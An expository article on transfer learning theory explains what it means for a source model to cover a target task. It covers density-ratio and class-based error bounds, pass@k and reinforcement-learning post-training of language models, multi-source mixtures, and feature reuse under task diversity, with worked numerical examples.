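# Transfer learning theory and fine-tuning: when a source model covers the target

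## What it means for a source model to cover a target

Transfer learning methods reuse what a machine-learning model learned on one task, the source, for a different task, the target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a violinist, who can learn the piano faster than other people because the two instruments share some musical knowledge. Knowing how to ride a bicycle, by contrast, doesn't help someone learn the piano. Using a source can also make performance on the target worse than ignoring it would, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, a Spanish speaker learning French may use the wrong word or verb ending because the two languages are so similar.

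Transfer learning is attractive because examples of the target task are often scarce or expensive, while source examples are plentiful. Its most familiar form today is fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained network on target data. Developers of large language models routinely do one long training run on general text, then shorter runs for particular uses. Whether transfer works depends on how much of what the target needs is provided by the source, which theorists usually call coverage. The word has at least four meanings, and a model can cover a target in one sense but not at all in another.

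### Source, target and the gap between them

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) uses the standard setup, with a source distribution P and a target distribution Q. Both are over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct output, such as a label. The learner has labelled examples from P, and perhaps a few from Q, and must predict well on Q. It chooses a function h from a hypothesis class H, the set of functions available to it. For a neural network, H contains one function for every setting of the weights.

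A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, and the average loss on target data is the target risk, R_Q(h) = E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)]. The excess risk is the amount by which h falls short of the best function in the class:

excess risk of h on Q = R_Q(h) − min over h′ in H of R_Q(h′)

If the best classifier in H mislabels 5% of the target photographs and the learner's choice mislabels 8%, the excess risk is 3 percentage points. Excess risk compares the learner's choice only with the best classifier in H, so a model can have small excess risk and still be poor if every classifier in H is poor. Many theorems rule this out by assuming realizability, meaning that H contains the true target function or, for models that output probabilities, the true target distribution. This assumption makes proofs much easier but is hard to check for real data.

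P and Q can differ in their support, which is the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives positive probability. They can also differ in how likely they make each input. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) measures how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. Suppose children make up 2% of patients in the source hospital's records and 20% at the target hospital. The density ratio is then 10 for children and about 0.8 for adults. If the source hospital treated no children, the ratio for children would be infinite, and part of the target's support would lie outside the source's.

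The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes all these ratios in one number, the average under Q of the log density ratio: KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(x)/P(x))]. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, the divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is about 0.51, while the reverse is about 0.37. The divergence is infinite if Q can produce something that P cannot. Because it is an average, it can be modest even when a few rare outcomes have enormous ratios, which matters a lot when those outcomes are the ones someone wants.

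### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x for the prompt and y = (y₁, y₂, …) for the response. The probability of the whole response is a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To generate each token of text, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The reinforcement-learning literature calls such a distribution a policy. The source is the text of the model's first training run, and the target is a distribution over good responses. These may be correct proofs, working code, or responses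 that show a particular manner of behaving. Some theorists model a manner of behaving as a latent concept, an unobserved variable that selects among the behaviours a model can produce.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical three-stage pipeline of next-token prediction on general text, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in a very large body of text. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida,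 internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to chosen pairs of prompts and responses. According to Lambert, it mainly teaches formatting and the basis of instruction-following.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

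Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a mechanical correctness check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests. An outcome reward is based only on the finished answer, while a process reward gives feedback on each step. Whether the reward comes from a learned model or a mechanical check, training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the goal as maximizing the average of r(x, y)/c − KL(π‖π_ref). Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy (the starting model), and the constant c sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

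Best-of-N leaves the weights alone. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The matching measure of performance is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single task on which every independent attempt succeeds with the same probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@k of 64% at k = 20 and 99.4% at k = 100. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, pass@k equals the expected reward of best-of-k. To estimate it, evaluators draw n ≥ k responses, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), researchers judge RLVR almost entirely by pass@k.

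The formula applies to each task separately, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into it can be badly misleading. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one sample each and 56% with 250 samples each. If each issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved per sample, the model would have solved essentially all of them with 250 samples. The shortfall means that its chance of success varied widely across issues and was close to zero on many of them.

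### Four things that coverage can mean

Someone who states that a source covers a target may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) the hypothesis class contains the target function;
- (b) the source data fall where the target data fall;
- (c) the learned features suffice to express the target;
- (d) the trained model gives target responses usable probability.

The choice of architecture determines (a) before any training. A straight line cannot follow a sine wave, however much data the learner has. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes a similar but subtler limit in language models. The last layer turns an internal vector of D numbers into scores for a vocabulary of V tokens, and when D is much smaller than V, no setting of the weights can reproduce some next-token distributions. The paper also shows that the model can still pick out the most likely next token and match its probability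 arbitrarily closely. So exact realizability can fail for a real language model with little practical harm, at least when a program always takes the top token.

Claim (b) concerns the two datasets and involves no model. It fails more often than one might expect. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) lists ordinary cases in which the density ratio is infinite. One is a truncated study, which records an outcome only if it falls in a certain range. Another is a plain shift, as when source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2. Transfer can still succeed in such cases. For example, if the class contains only straight lines, a line fitted on the source interval extends to the target interval.

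Claim (c) matters when a developer keeps most of a network fixed and trains only a small part on top. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified language model of this type. The probability of the next token is proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ⟩), where φ is a fixed list of features of the text so far and the candidate token, and training adjusts only the weights θ. If nothing in φ records whether a bracket is still open, no choice of θ will make the model close its brackets reliably. Retraining the whole network might, since the full class may well contain a network that tracks brackets.

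Finally, the trained model's probabilities can fail to cover the target even when everything else is in order. Chen and colleagues give an example of this, though they use it for a different purpose. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, 0 and 1, and the target distribution produces 1 with probability 0.001. The hypothesis class contains every distribution that gives 1 a probability of at most one half, so it contains the target. The learner sees 1,000 examples from the target and picks the distribution that makes them most likely, which sets the probability of 1 to its observed frequency. With probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, the sample contains no 1s, and the trained model gives response 1 a probability of zero. Claim (a) holds, and so does (b), since source and target are the same distribution. Features are not the obstacle either, because the learner has only one number to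 learn and can choose any value up to one half. Yet if 1 is the response that earns the reward, best-of-N fails for every N because the trained model never produces it.

Clay and colleagues produced a similar gap in real networks. They measured how often several models produced one target string, a misquoted film line about a box of chocolates. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, never produced it in 10,000 samples. After supervised fine-tuning on data in which the quotation made up 20% of the examples, it produced the line 42.8% of the time. Both versions have the same architecture and so the same hypothesis class, which evidently contains a model that can produce the line. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the complete string took the fine-tuned version to 100% and left the original at zero. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, reached 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only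 10%. The all-or-nothing reward partly explains these failures, since Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when the researchers gave partial credit for near matches.

### Coverage as a matter of degree

The zero in the two-response example cannot occur in a model that ends in a softmax. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token has positive probability at every step, and so does every response, since its probability is the product of its token probabilities. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models therefore assign a little probability to every irregular way of cutting a text into tokens, including ones that never occur in their training data. Some sampling settings do create zeros by discarding unlikely tokens, but the model's own distribution has none. Every such model therefore covers every target in the strict sense of support, so that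 sense cannot be used to tell models apart.

They differ in the size of the probability. A response with probability p takes 1/p samples to appear on average. A response with probability 1 in 1,000 appears within 3,000 samples 95% of the time, which takes little compute. For a response with probability 1 in 10^30, a machine drawing a billion responses a second would need about 30 trillion years on average. A response of 100 tokens has about this probability if each token has probability one half given the tokens before it. Almost any particular long response is therefore too improbable to find by sampling. For best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the relevant p is the combined probability of all the responses that would count as correct. Clay and colleagues' task was hard partly because only one string counted.

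Whether a probability is too small depends on the number of samples. Malladi and colleagues note that if every sample for a prompt earns zero reward, reinforcement learning gets no gradient from that prompt, and so no information about which way to move the weights. With 16 samples per prompt, about 81% of attempts at a prompt include a success if p = 0.1, but fewer than 2% do if p = 0.001. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly measures support empirically, by tracking which questions a model answers correctly at least once in a stated number of samples. Clay and colleagues' zero hits in 10,000 samples likewise suggest only that the true probability is below roughly 0.03%.

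### One word, opposite directions

Researchers use the word coverage for several different quantities, some of which are better when large and others when small. In *Large Language Monkeys*, it is the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, equate it with pass@k, and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) ties it to success under repeated sampling, so "coverage shrinkage" is undesirable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes coverage as the probability mass a pre-trained model assigns to high-quality responses. Larger values are better in all four papers. But the coverage profile of Chen and colleagues measures what the model misses, so smaller values are better. In *TailSFT*, Malladi and colleagues use both conventions. They define coverage by the profile but measure it in experiments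 by pass@16, where larger is better.

From here on, coverage without a qualifier means only the general idea that the source gives enough weight to what the target needs. The numbers have their own names:

| Name | What it measures | Good when |
|---|---|---|
| Solution coverage | Share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k) | Large |
| Coverage profile | Probability that a response drawn from the target is at least N times less likely under the model | Small |
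| Coverage coefficient | Largest (for some researchers, average) ratio of the target policy's probability for a response to the base model's | Small |

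## When low error on the source implies low error on the target

A developer can often measure a model's error on the source but not on the target, because target labels are scarce. Many theorems therefore bound target error using source error and some measure of the difference between the two distributions. For the same pair of distributions, a bound based on one measure can be useful while a bound based on another allows almost any error.

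### The change-of-measure bound

Suppose that source and target differ only in how often each input occurs, and that a given input has the same correct output in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Let L(x) be a model's loss on input x, which is never negative. The average loss on the target weights each L(x) by Q(x). Writing Q(x) as P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) turns this into an average over source inputs, and replacing the ratio by its largest value gives the change-of-measure bound:

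E_Q[L(x)] = E_P[L(x) × Q(x)/P(x)] ≤ (largest value of Q(x)/P(x)) × E_P[L(x)]

For example, let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0, 0.1]. The target density is 10 on its interval and the source density is 1, so the largest ratio of target to source density is 10. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of source inputs can then be wrong on up to 10% of target inputs. Its target error is 10% if all its mistakes lie between 0 and 0.1, and zero if they all lie above 0.1.

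The equality in the formula also suggests weighting each source example by its density ratio during training as a remedy. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such estimates have large variance, and that the method does not apply when the source fails to cover the target, as is typical in high dimensions. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 3 apart, the density ratio is unbounded, and its average under the target is e⁹, or about 8,100. In 100 dimensions, even a mild shift of half a standard deviation in each coordinate makes the average e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

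### A divergence that depends on the hypothesis class

The density ratio registers every difference between P and Q, including differences that have no effect on the classifiers a learner is choosing among. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a divergence that depends on the hypothesis class H. Write err_P(h) and err_Q(h) for the error rates of a classifier h with two possible outputs. For every h in H,

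err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

P and Q may assign different probabilities to the set of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree plus the error rate of h*. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

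A developer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier, chosen from functions similar to those in H, to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on target labels. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of both mailboxes, and the group marks them as spam but the new user wants them. Any filter will misclassify each newsletter for either the group or the new user, so λ is at least 10 percentage points, however similar the emails in the two mailboxes are.

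Neither bound is always better. In the uniform example, let H contain the threshold classifiers, which output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between their cut-offs. The interval [0, 0.1] has probability 1 under the target and 0.1 under the source, so ½d is 0.9. Even if λ is zero, the class-based bound allows 91% target error, compared with 10% from the change-of-measure bound. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example where the class-based bound is better. Source inputs lie evenly on one sphere, target inputs lie evenly on a sphere of a different size with the same centre, and H contains classifiers that divide space by a plane through the centre. The density ratio is infinite because the spheres don't meet, but d is zero because any two planes cut both spheres in the same proportions.

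A better algorithm can't remove the need for these conditions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this for learners that see labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Under covariate shift, such a learner can fail if the input distributions are far apart, even when λ is small. It can also fail when the input distributions are similar, if no classifier in H does well on both the source and the target.

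Two simple cases show why. Suppose H contains two classifiers that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, and that one of them is perfect on both distributions. Both fit the source labels equally well, so a learner without target labels can only guess which one is right. Now suppose that inputs lie on a fine grid, with the source on the even-numbered points and the target on the odd-numbered ones, and that H contains thresholds. Every interval has almost the same probability under both distributions, so d is close to zero. Yet every even point may have label 1 and every odd point label 0, and the learner could not detect this from its data.

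The impossibility results also cover reweighting. Ben-David and colleagues describe tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, even though weighting the source examples to match the target greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in another. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner add that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect.

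One popular approach tries to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce similar internal features for source and target inputs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where the features match and source error is low, but transfer fails. Making the features match can also merge inputs that need different labels, which raises λ.

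### Targets that mix several sources

Several sources together may cover a target that none of them covers alone. Yishay Mansour, Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh model this problem, and Ben-David and colleagues relate their own work to that model. The target is a mixture of k source distributions, Q = w₁P₁ + … + w_kP_k, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A single function gives the correct output for every input. Each source i has a predictor hᵢ whose average loss on Pᵢ is at most ε.

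Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can fail badly. Suppose one source contains only children, for whom the correct output is 0, and another contains only adults, for whom it is 1. The first predictor always outputs 0 and the second always outputs 1, so each is perfect on its own source. Their plain average is off by 0.5 for every patient because it always outputs 0.5. Other fixed weights reduce the error on one group but increase it by the same amount on the other, so the average error on an equal mixture of children and adults is still 0.5.

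Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead give each predictor more weight on the inputs that are common in its own source:

h(x) = Σᵢ [wᵢPᵢ(x)/Q(x)] × hᵢ(x)

This rule uses the first predictor for children and the second for adults, and makes no errors. It works in general when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. The loss of h at x is then at most Σᵢ [wᵢPᵢ(x)/Q(x)] × (loss of hᵢ at x). Averaging over the target weights each x by Q(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves Σᵢ wᵢ × (average loss of hᵢ on Pᵢ). Each of these average losses is at most ε, so their weighted average is too.

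The three researchers also proved that some single combination of this form has a loss only slightly above ε on every possible mixture, so a developer can do well without knowing the mixture weights. But the rule requires each source's density at x, which is very hard to estimate for images or long texts.

### How much a source example is worth

With a fixed divergence, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues never falls to zero, however much source data the learner has. This is often too pessimistic. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure instead how quickly target error falls as source error falls. They say that a source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C,

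excess risk of h on Q ≤ C × (excess risk of h on P)^(1/ρ) for every h in H

Suppose H contains thresholds and the correct cut-off is 0. Target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], while source inputs have density 2x on the same interval, so they are rare near the cut-off. A classifier that puts the cut-off at t is wrong on a fraction t² of source inputs and t of target inputs, so ρ = 2. A source error of 1% means a target error of 10%, and a source error of 0.01% means a target error of 1%. The density ratio, 1/(2x), is unbounded near 0, so the change-of-measure bound gives no guarantee, but target error still goes to zero as source data accumulate.

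The exponent converts source examples into target examples. In Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, the setting is one where the same classifier is best on both distributions. With n_P source examples and n_Q target examples, the best excess risk that any method can guarantee is then of order

(n_P^(1/ρ) + n_Q)^(−1/(2−β))

Here β runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when labels are less noisy. The source contributes an effective sample size of n_P^(1/ρ). Ignoring constants, 10,000 source examples count as 10,000 target examples at ρ = 1, 100 at ρ = 2 and 10 at ρ = 4.

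The exponent ρ depends on the direction of transfer. If we swap the source and target in the threshold example, a source error of t means a target error of only t², so ρ falls to ½. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source examples then count as 100 million target examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe call cases with ρ below 1 super-transfer. They arise when source inputs cluster more closely around the cut-off than target inputs do, or when source labels are cleaner, as with controlled laboratory data for the source and noisy field data for the target.

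Whether low source error implies low target error also depends on the hypothesis class. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) constructs distributions on which widening a two-layer neural network makes the best source classifier more accurate on the target, but can also raise the transfer exponent ρ, making each source example less useful for the target. A developer who knew that classifier's target error and ρ at each width could choose the best width. The paper proves that no procedure without this knowledge can always match that choice, and that the procedure's error can fall arbitrarily more slowly as data accumulate.

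### Combining source and target data

When a developer has some target labels, the simplest way to use both datasets is to minimize a weighted sum, α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error). Ben-David and colleagues showed that this sum differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α reduces the bias from the source but relies more on the small target sample. On a sentiment-classification problem, they found that intermediate values of α worked better than using source data alone, using target data alone or weighting all examples equally.

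In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe ask when two datasets together can do better than the more useful one alone. Their weak modulus of transfer, δ(ε), is the largest target excess risk among functions in H with source excess risk at most ε. Suppose source data alone can guarantee a source excess risk of ε_P, and target data alone a target excess risk of ε_Q. The best target guarantee from the weak modulus is then the smaller of ε_Q and δ(ε_P), which a developer could get by discarding the less useful dataset. The strong modulus, in simplified form, is the largest target excess risk among functions with source excess risk at most ε_P and target excess risk at most ε_Q.

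The difference matters when the source contains misleading cues. Consider three image classifiers with these made-up excess risks:

| Classifier relies on | Excess risk on source | Excess risk on target |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0% | 0% |
| Background colour | 0% | 30% |
| Texture | 20% | 2% |

Let ε_P be 1% and ε_Q be 5%. The source data leave the shape and background-colour classifiers as candidates, so δ(ε_P) is 30%. The target data leave the shape and texture classifiers, so the weak modulus is 5%. Together, the datasets leave only the shape classifier, so the strong modulus is zero. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the two moduli always give the same guarantee when the loss is convex and H contains every average of its members, as in linear regression.

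Poor ways of combining source and target data produce negative transfer. Suppose there is only one possible input, whose label is always 1 in the target and always 0 in the source. Fitting a model to the pooled data gives the wrong label whenever the source dataset is larger, even though a single target example would have been enough to give the right one. Hanneke and Kpotufe model fine-tuning as keeping only the functions that do well on the source and then choosing among them by target error, much as a developer might freeze most of a network's layers and train the rest. This works well when source and target share a best function, but it fails when every function that does well on the source does badly on the target, because the first step discards all the functions that do well on the target.

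One procedure builds a set of functions compatible with the source data and another compatible with the target data. It chooses a function from the overlap if there is one, and otherwise from the target set. Its guarantee is never worse than the one from target data alone, so it avoids negative transfer without requiring knowledge of how the source and target distributions are related. The procedure is mainly theoretical, although it is computationally practical for linear regression.

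Pooling source and target data can do harm even when both have the same best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe's paper on multitask learning constructs noisy tasks on which pooling leaves an expected target excess risk of at least 25%, while the error from target data alone keeps falling as the target sample grows. In the noisiest case, 100 target examples and 80,000 source examples are enough to produce this excess risk. Random errors in the large source sample overwhelm the information in the small target sample.

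More sources don't necessarily help when labels are noisy and the relevant sources are unknown. Hanneke and Kpotufe's no-free-lunch theorem covers a very large number of sources, each with a few examples, which all share the target's best classifier. Some have transfer exponent ρ = 1 and others have much larger exponents. They prove that no algorithm working from the data alone can guarantee a better rate than target data would give by themselves, because the useful sources are mixed with many poor ones that look just as good. Given a ranking of the sources by transfer exponent, a simple procedure can reach any desired accuracy with enough sources. Pooling everything is close to optimal when labels have little noise (β = 1).

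### Transfer beyond the source's support

In the example of the two spheres, transfer succeeded although no target input could occur in the source. Kalavasis and colleagues prove something similar for polynomials of low degree. Let f* be the true function and f the learned one, both polynomials of degree at most d. If the target Q is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal distributions and for uniform distributions on an interval, then

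E_Q[(f − f*)²] ≤ C_d × (largest value of P(x)/Q(x))^(2d) × E_P[(f − f*)²]

where C_d depends only on the degree. The density ratio is upside down compared with the change-of-measure bound. If the source is uniform on [0, ½] and the target on [0, 1], then Q/P is infinite on half the target, but P/Q is never more than 2. The inequality holds because a polynomial of low degree can't stay close to zero over a sizeable part of a region and be large over the rest.

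For distributions with no overlap, a second version compares both with a log-concave distribution μ that covers them. The factor becomes C_d × (largest Q/μ) × (largest P/μ)^(2d). If the source is uniform on [0, 1], the target is uniform on [1, 2] and μ is uniform on [0, 2], both ratios are 2. Apart from C_d, the factor is then 8 for straight lines, 2,048 for degree 5 and about 2 trillion for degree 20. Coverage of the inputs is therefore sufficient for transfer under covariate shift but not necessary. Without coverage, the guarantee depends on a strong restriction on the functions, and it weakens very quickly as that restriction loosens.

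Low degree alone doesn't guarantee transfer when inputs are discrete. Kalavasis and colleagues consider inputs made of n coordinates, each either −1 or 1. The source contains only inputs whose first coordinate is −1, while the target contains all inputs equally often. The polynomial x₁ + 1 has degree 1 and equals zero on every source input. It equals 2 on half the target inputs, so its average square over the whole target is 2. A learner could add any multiple of it to a correct answer without changing the source error. The researchers show that this is the only kind of obstacle for low-degree polynomials in this setting, and that transfer holds if the error f − f* does not depend too heavily on any single coordinate.

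They also compared a polynomial with a neural network on a smooth function of two inputs, sin(2πx) × sin(2πy). They trained both on points with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, then plotted the predictions for x and y between −5 and 5. The polynomial, of degree 20, matched the function over a significant part of the area outside the training region. The network, with six layers and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), failed completely there. This is only one function, and its smoothness suits polynomials, but the network's failure is enough to show that no similar inequality holds for neural networks in general.

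### Faster rates and the limits of reweighting

Earlier results on covariate shift suggested that combining source and target data gives no faster convergence rate than the better dataset alone. Those results took the worst case over a broad family of distribution pairs, including very irregular ones. In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, Zhou and Yang (2025) instead fixed a pair of smooth densities, with the target uniform on [0, 1] and the source becoming rare near 0. They found that an estimator using both datasets can converge faster than one using either alone when the source is rare enough near 0 and the target sample is somewhat smaller than the source sample.

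*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) extends this to unbounded inputs. It defines a transfer function, E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)], where Q is the target distribution and p is the source density. This function is large when the target often produces inputs that are rare in the source. The largest γ for which it stays finite determines the convergence rate for source data, and the same calculation with the target density determines the rate for target data.

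In one of his examples, both distributions are exponential, the source density falls twice as fast as the target's, and the unknown function has a bounded slope. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error is n^(−1/2) with n source examples alone and m^(−2/3) with m target examples alone. Using both gives (nm)^(−1/3) if m lies between √n and n. With a million source examples and about 31,600 target examples, the squared error is 0.001 for either dataset alone and about 0.0003 for both together. Combining them helps because the source supplies many examples of common inputs and the target supplies the rare, large ones.

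The moduli of transfer do not capture this gain because they reduce each function to its average risk on P and on Q, and these averages do not show where in the input space each dataset is informative. Functions with a bounded slope form a convex class, so the weak and strong moduli give the same guarantee here.

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, drop the assumption of covariate shift and study the effect of giving the source a total weight u and the target 1 − u. They define a distribution's local vote at an input as its density there multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. In their example, the target's vote at one input is 0.2 and the source's is −0.3. The weighted mixture's vote is then 0.2 − 0.5u, so its more likely label changes once u exceeds 0.4. The densities differ at other inputs, and so does this threshold, so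 a single weight can help in one region and cause negative transfer in another.

They also calculate how much a source is worth when its decision boundary tilts away from the target's. In their setting, the best guaranteed excess risk with n target and m source examples is of order

1 / (n + ms²/(1 + mτ²))

where s is the strength of the source's signal in the target's direction and τ limits the tilt. If s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, then 10,000 source examples are worth about 96 target examples, and a million are worth about 100. No further source data can raise the value above s²/τ² = 100, because they can't reveal how the source's boundary relates to the target's. Under a transfer exponent, by contrast, the value of the source grows without limit.

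Reweighting can't make use of some informative sources. If source labels are systematically the opposite of target labels, a developer can reverse them and get an accurate classifier. Chen and Feng show that a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, can't get the same result by giving the original examples nonnegative weights. When the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the weighted support vector machine's worst-case error is exponentially larger than that of the best unrestricted method.

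### Applying the bounds to a large network

Someone fine-tuning a large network can rarely calculate any of these guarantees. The density ratio between two collections of text is unknown, and both λ and ρ depend on target labels. Even the part of the class-based bound that needs no labels is impractical. When Ben-David and colleagues estimate d from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, they add an allowance for sampling error of

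4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/η))/m]

Here η is the permitted chance of failure and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. With V = 10, m = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the allowance is 0.57. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when the allowance is 1 or more. Networks with billions of weights can have VC dimensions in the billions, and at V = 1 billion, getting the allowance below 1 takes about 900 billion inputs from each distribution.

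The main problem is that the bounds cover every function in H with a given source error, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. A large network can fit the source and still behave in almost any way where the source has no data, so the weak modulus is close to its worst possible value whenever the target extends beyond the source's support. But training produces one particular function, and its behavior on new inputs depends on the training procedure as well as on H. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a simple linear network trained on inputs with one coordinate held fixed. Their transfer inequality applies to it early in training but stops applying after a critical time, although the data and the hypothesis class don't change.

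The bounds also assume that source and target use the same functions and the same loss. A developer may take a network that has learned to predict the next token, replace its last layer and train it to classify medical records. The source error then measures next-token prediction, and none of the bounds converts it into a classification error. The bounds have no term for the weights from which fine-tuning starts, although those weights, and the features they compute, are all that the developer takes from the source.

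## When learned features can be reused for a new task

Reusing a network means reusing its features, the intermediate values its layers compute from an input. The simplest method replaces the last layer with a new one, called the head, and trains the head on target data while the other layers stay frozen. The source model then covers the target if some head can compute the target function from the frozen features.

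### Task diversity

The standard model comes from *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020). Every task has the form y = f(h(x)) plus noise. All tasks share the feature map h, which turns an input into r numbers, but each task has its own head f. Inputs follow the same distribution in every task. The learner first fits one feature map and one head per task, using n examples from each of t source tasks. It then keeps the feature map and fits a new head to m target examples.

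Let C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the feature maps and of the heads, roughly their numbers of adjustable parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the target is at most

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)] + √[C(F)/m]

The first term falls as source data accumulate, and the target examples are needed only to fit the head. A learner that ignores the source must also learn the features from the target data, which gives a bound of √[(C(H) + C(F))/m]. If the feature map and the heads are both linear, with 10,000 inputs and 10 features, a learner that uses plentiful source data needs about a thousandth as many target examples for the same guarantee.

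The number ν measures the diversity of the source tasks. Using a wrong feature map increases the loss on source and target tasks, even when every task has the best possible head for that map. The source tasks have diversity ν if, for any wrong map, the increase on the worst-affected target is at most 1/ν times the average increase on the source tasks, plus a small additive error. When the heads are linear, each one is a vector of r weights, one for each feature, and the source tasks are diverse if their vectors span all r dimensions. For one particular target, the span only needs to contain that target's own weight vector.

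For example, suppose three features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The source tasks are to predict z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, and the target is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₃. None of the source labels depends on z₃, so a feature map that replaces z₃ with something irrelevant fits the source data just as well. With such a map, the best head outputs 0.6z₁, and its mean squared error is the average of (0.8z₃)², or 0.64. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. More examples of the same source tasks can't reduce the 0.64 error, and neither can more target examples while the features stay frozen.

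Transfer can also require much more source data when the source tasks span a direction only weakly. If the source tasks are to predict z₁, z₂ and 0.1z₃, they span all three dimensions, but ν is about 100 times smaller than if the last task were to predict z₃ itself. The first term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of source data, so the same guarantee takes about 10,000 times as much data. The bound is only an upper bound, so the amount actually needed may be smaller.

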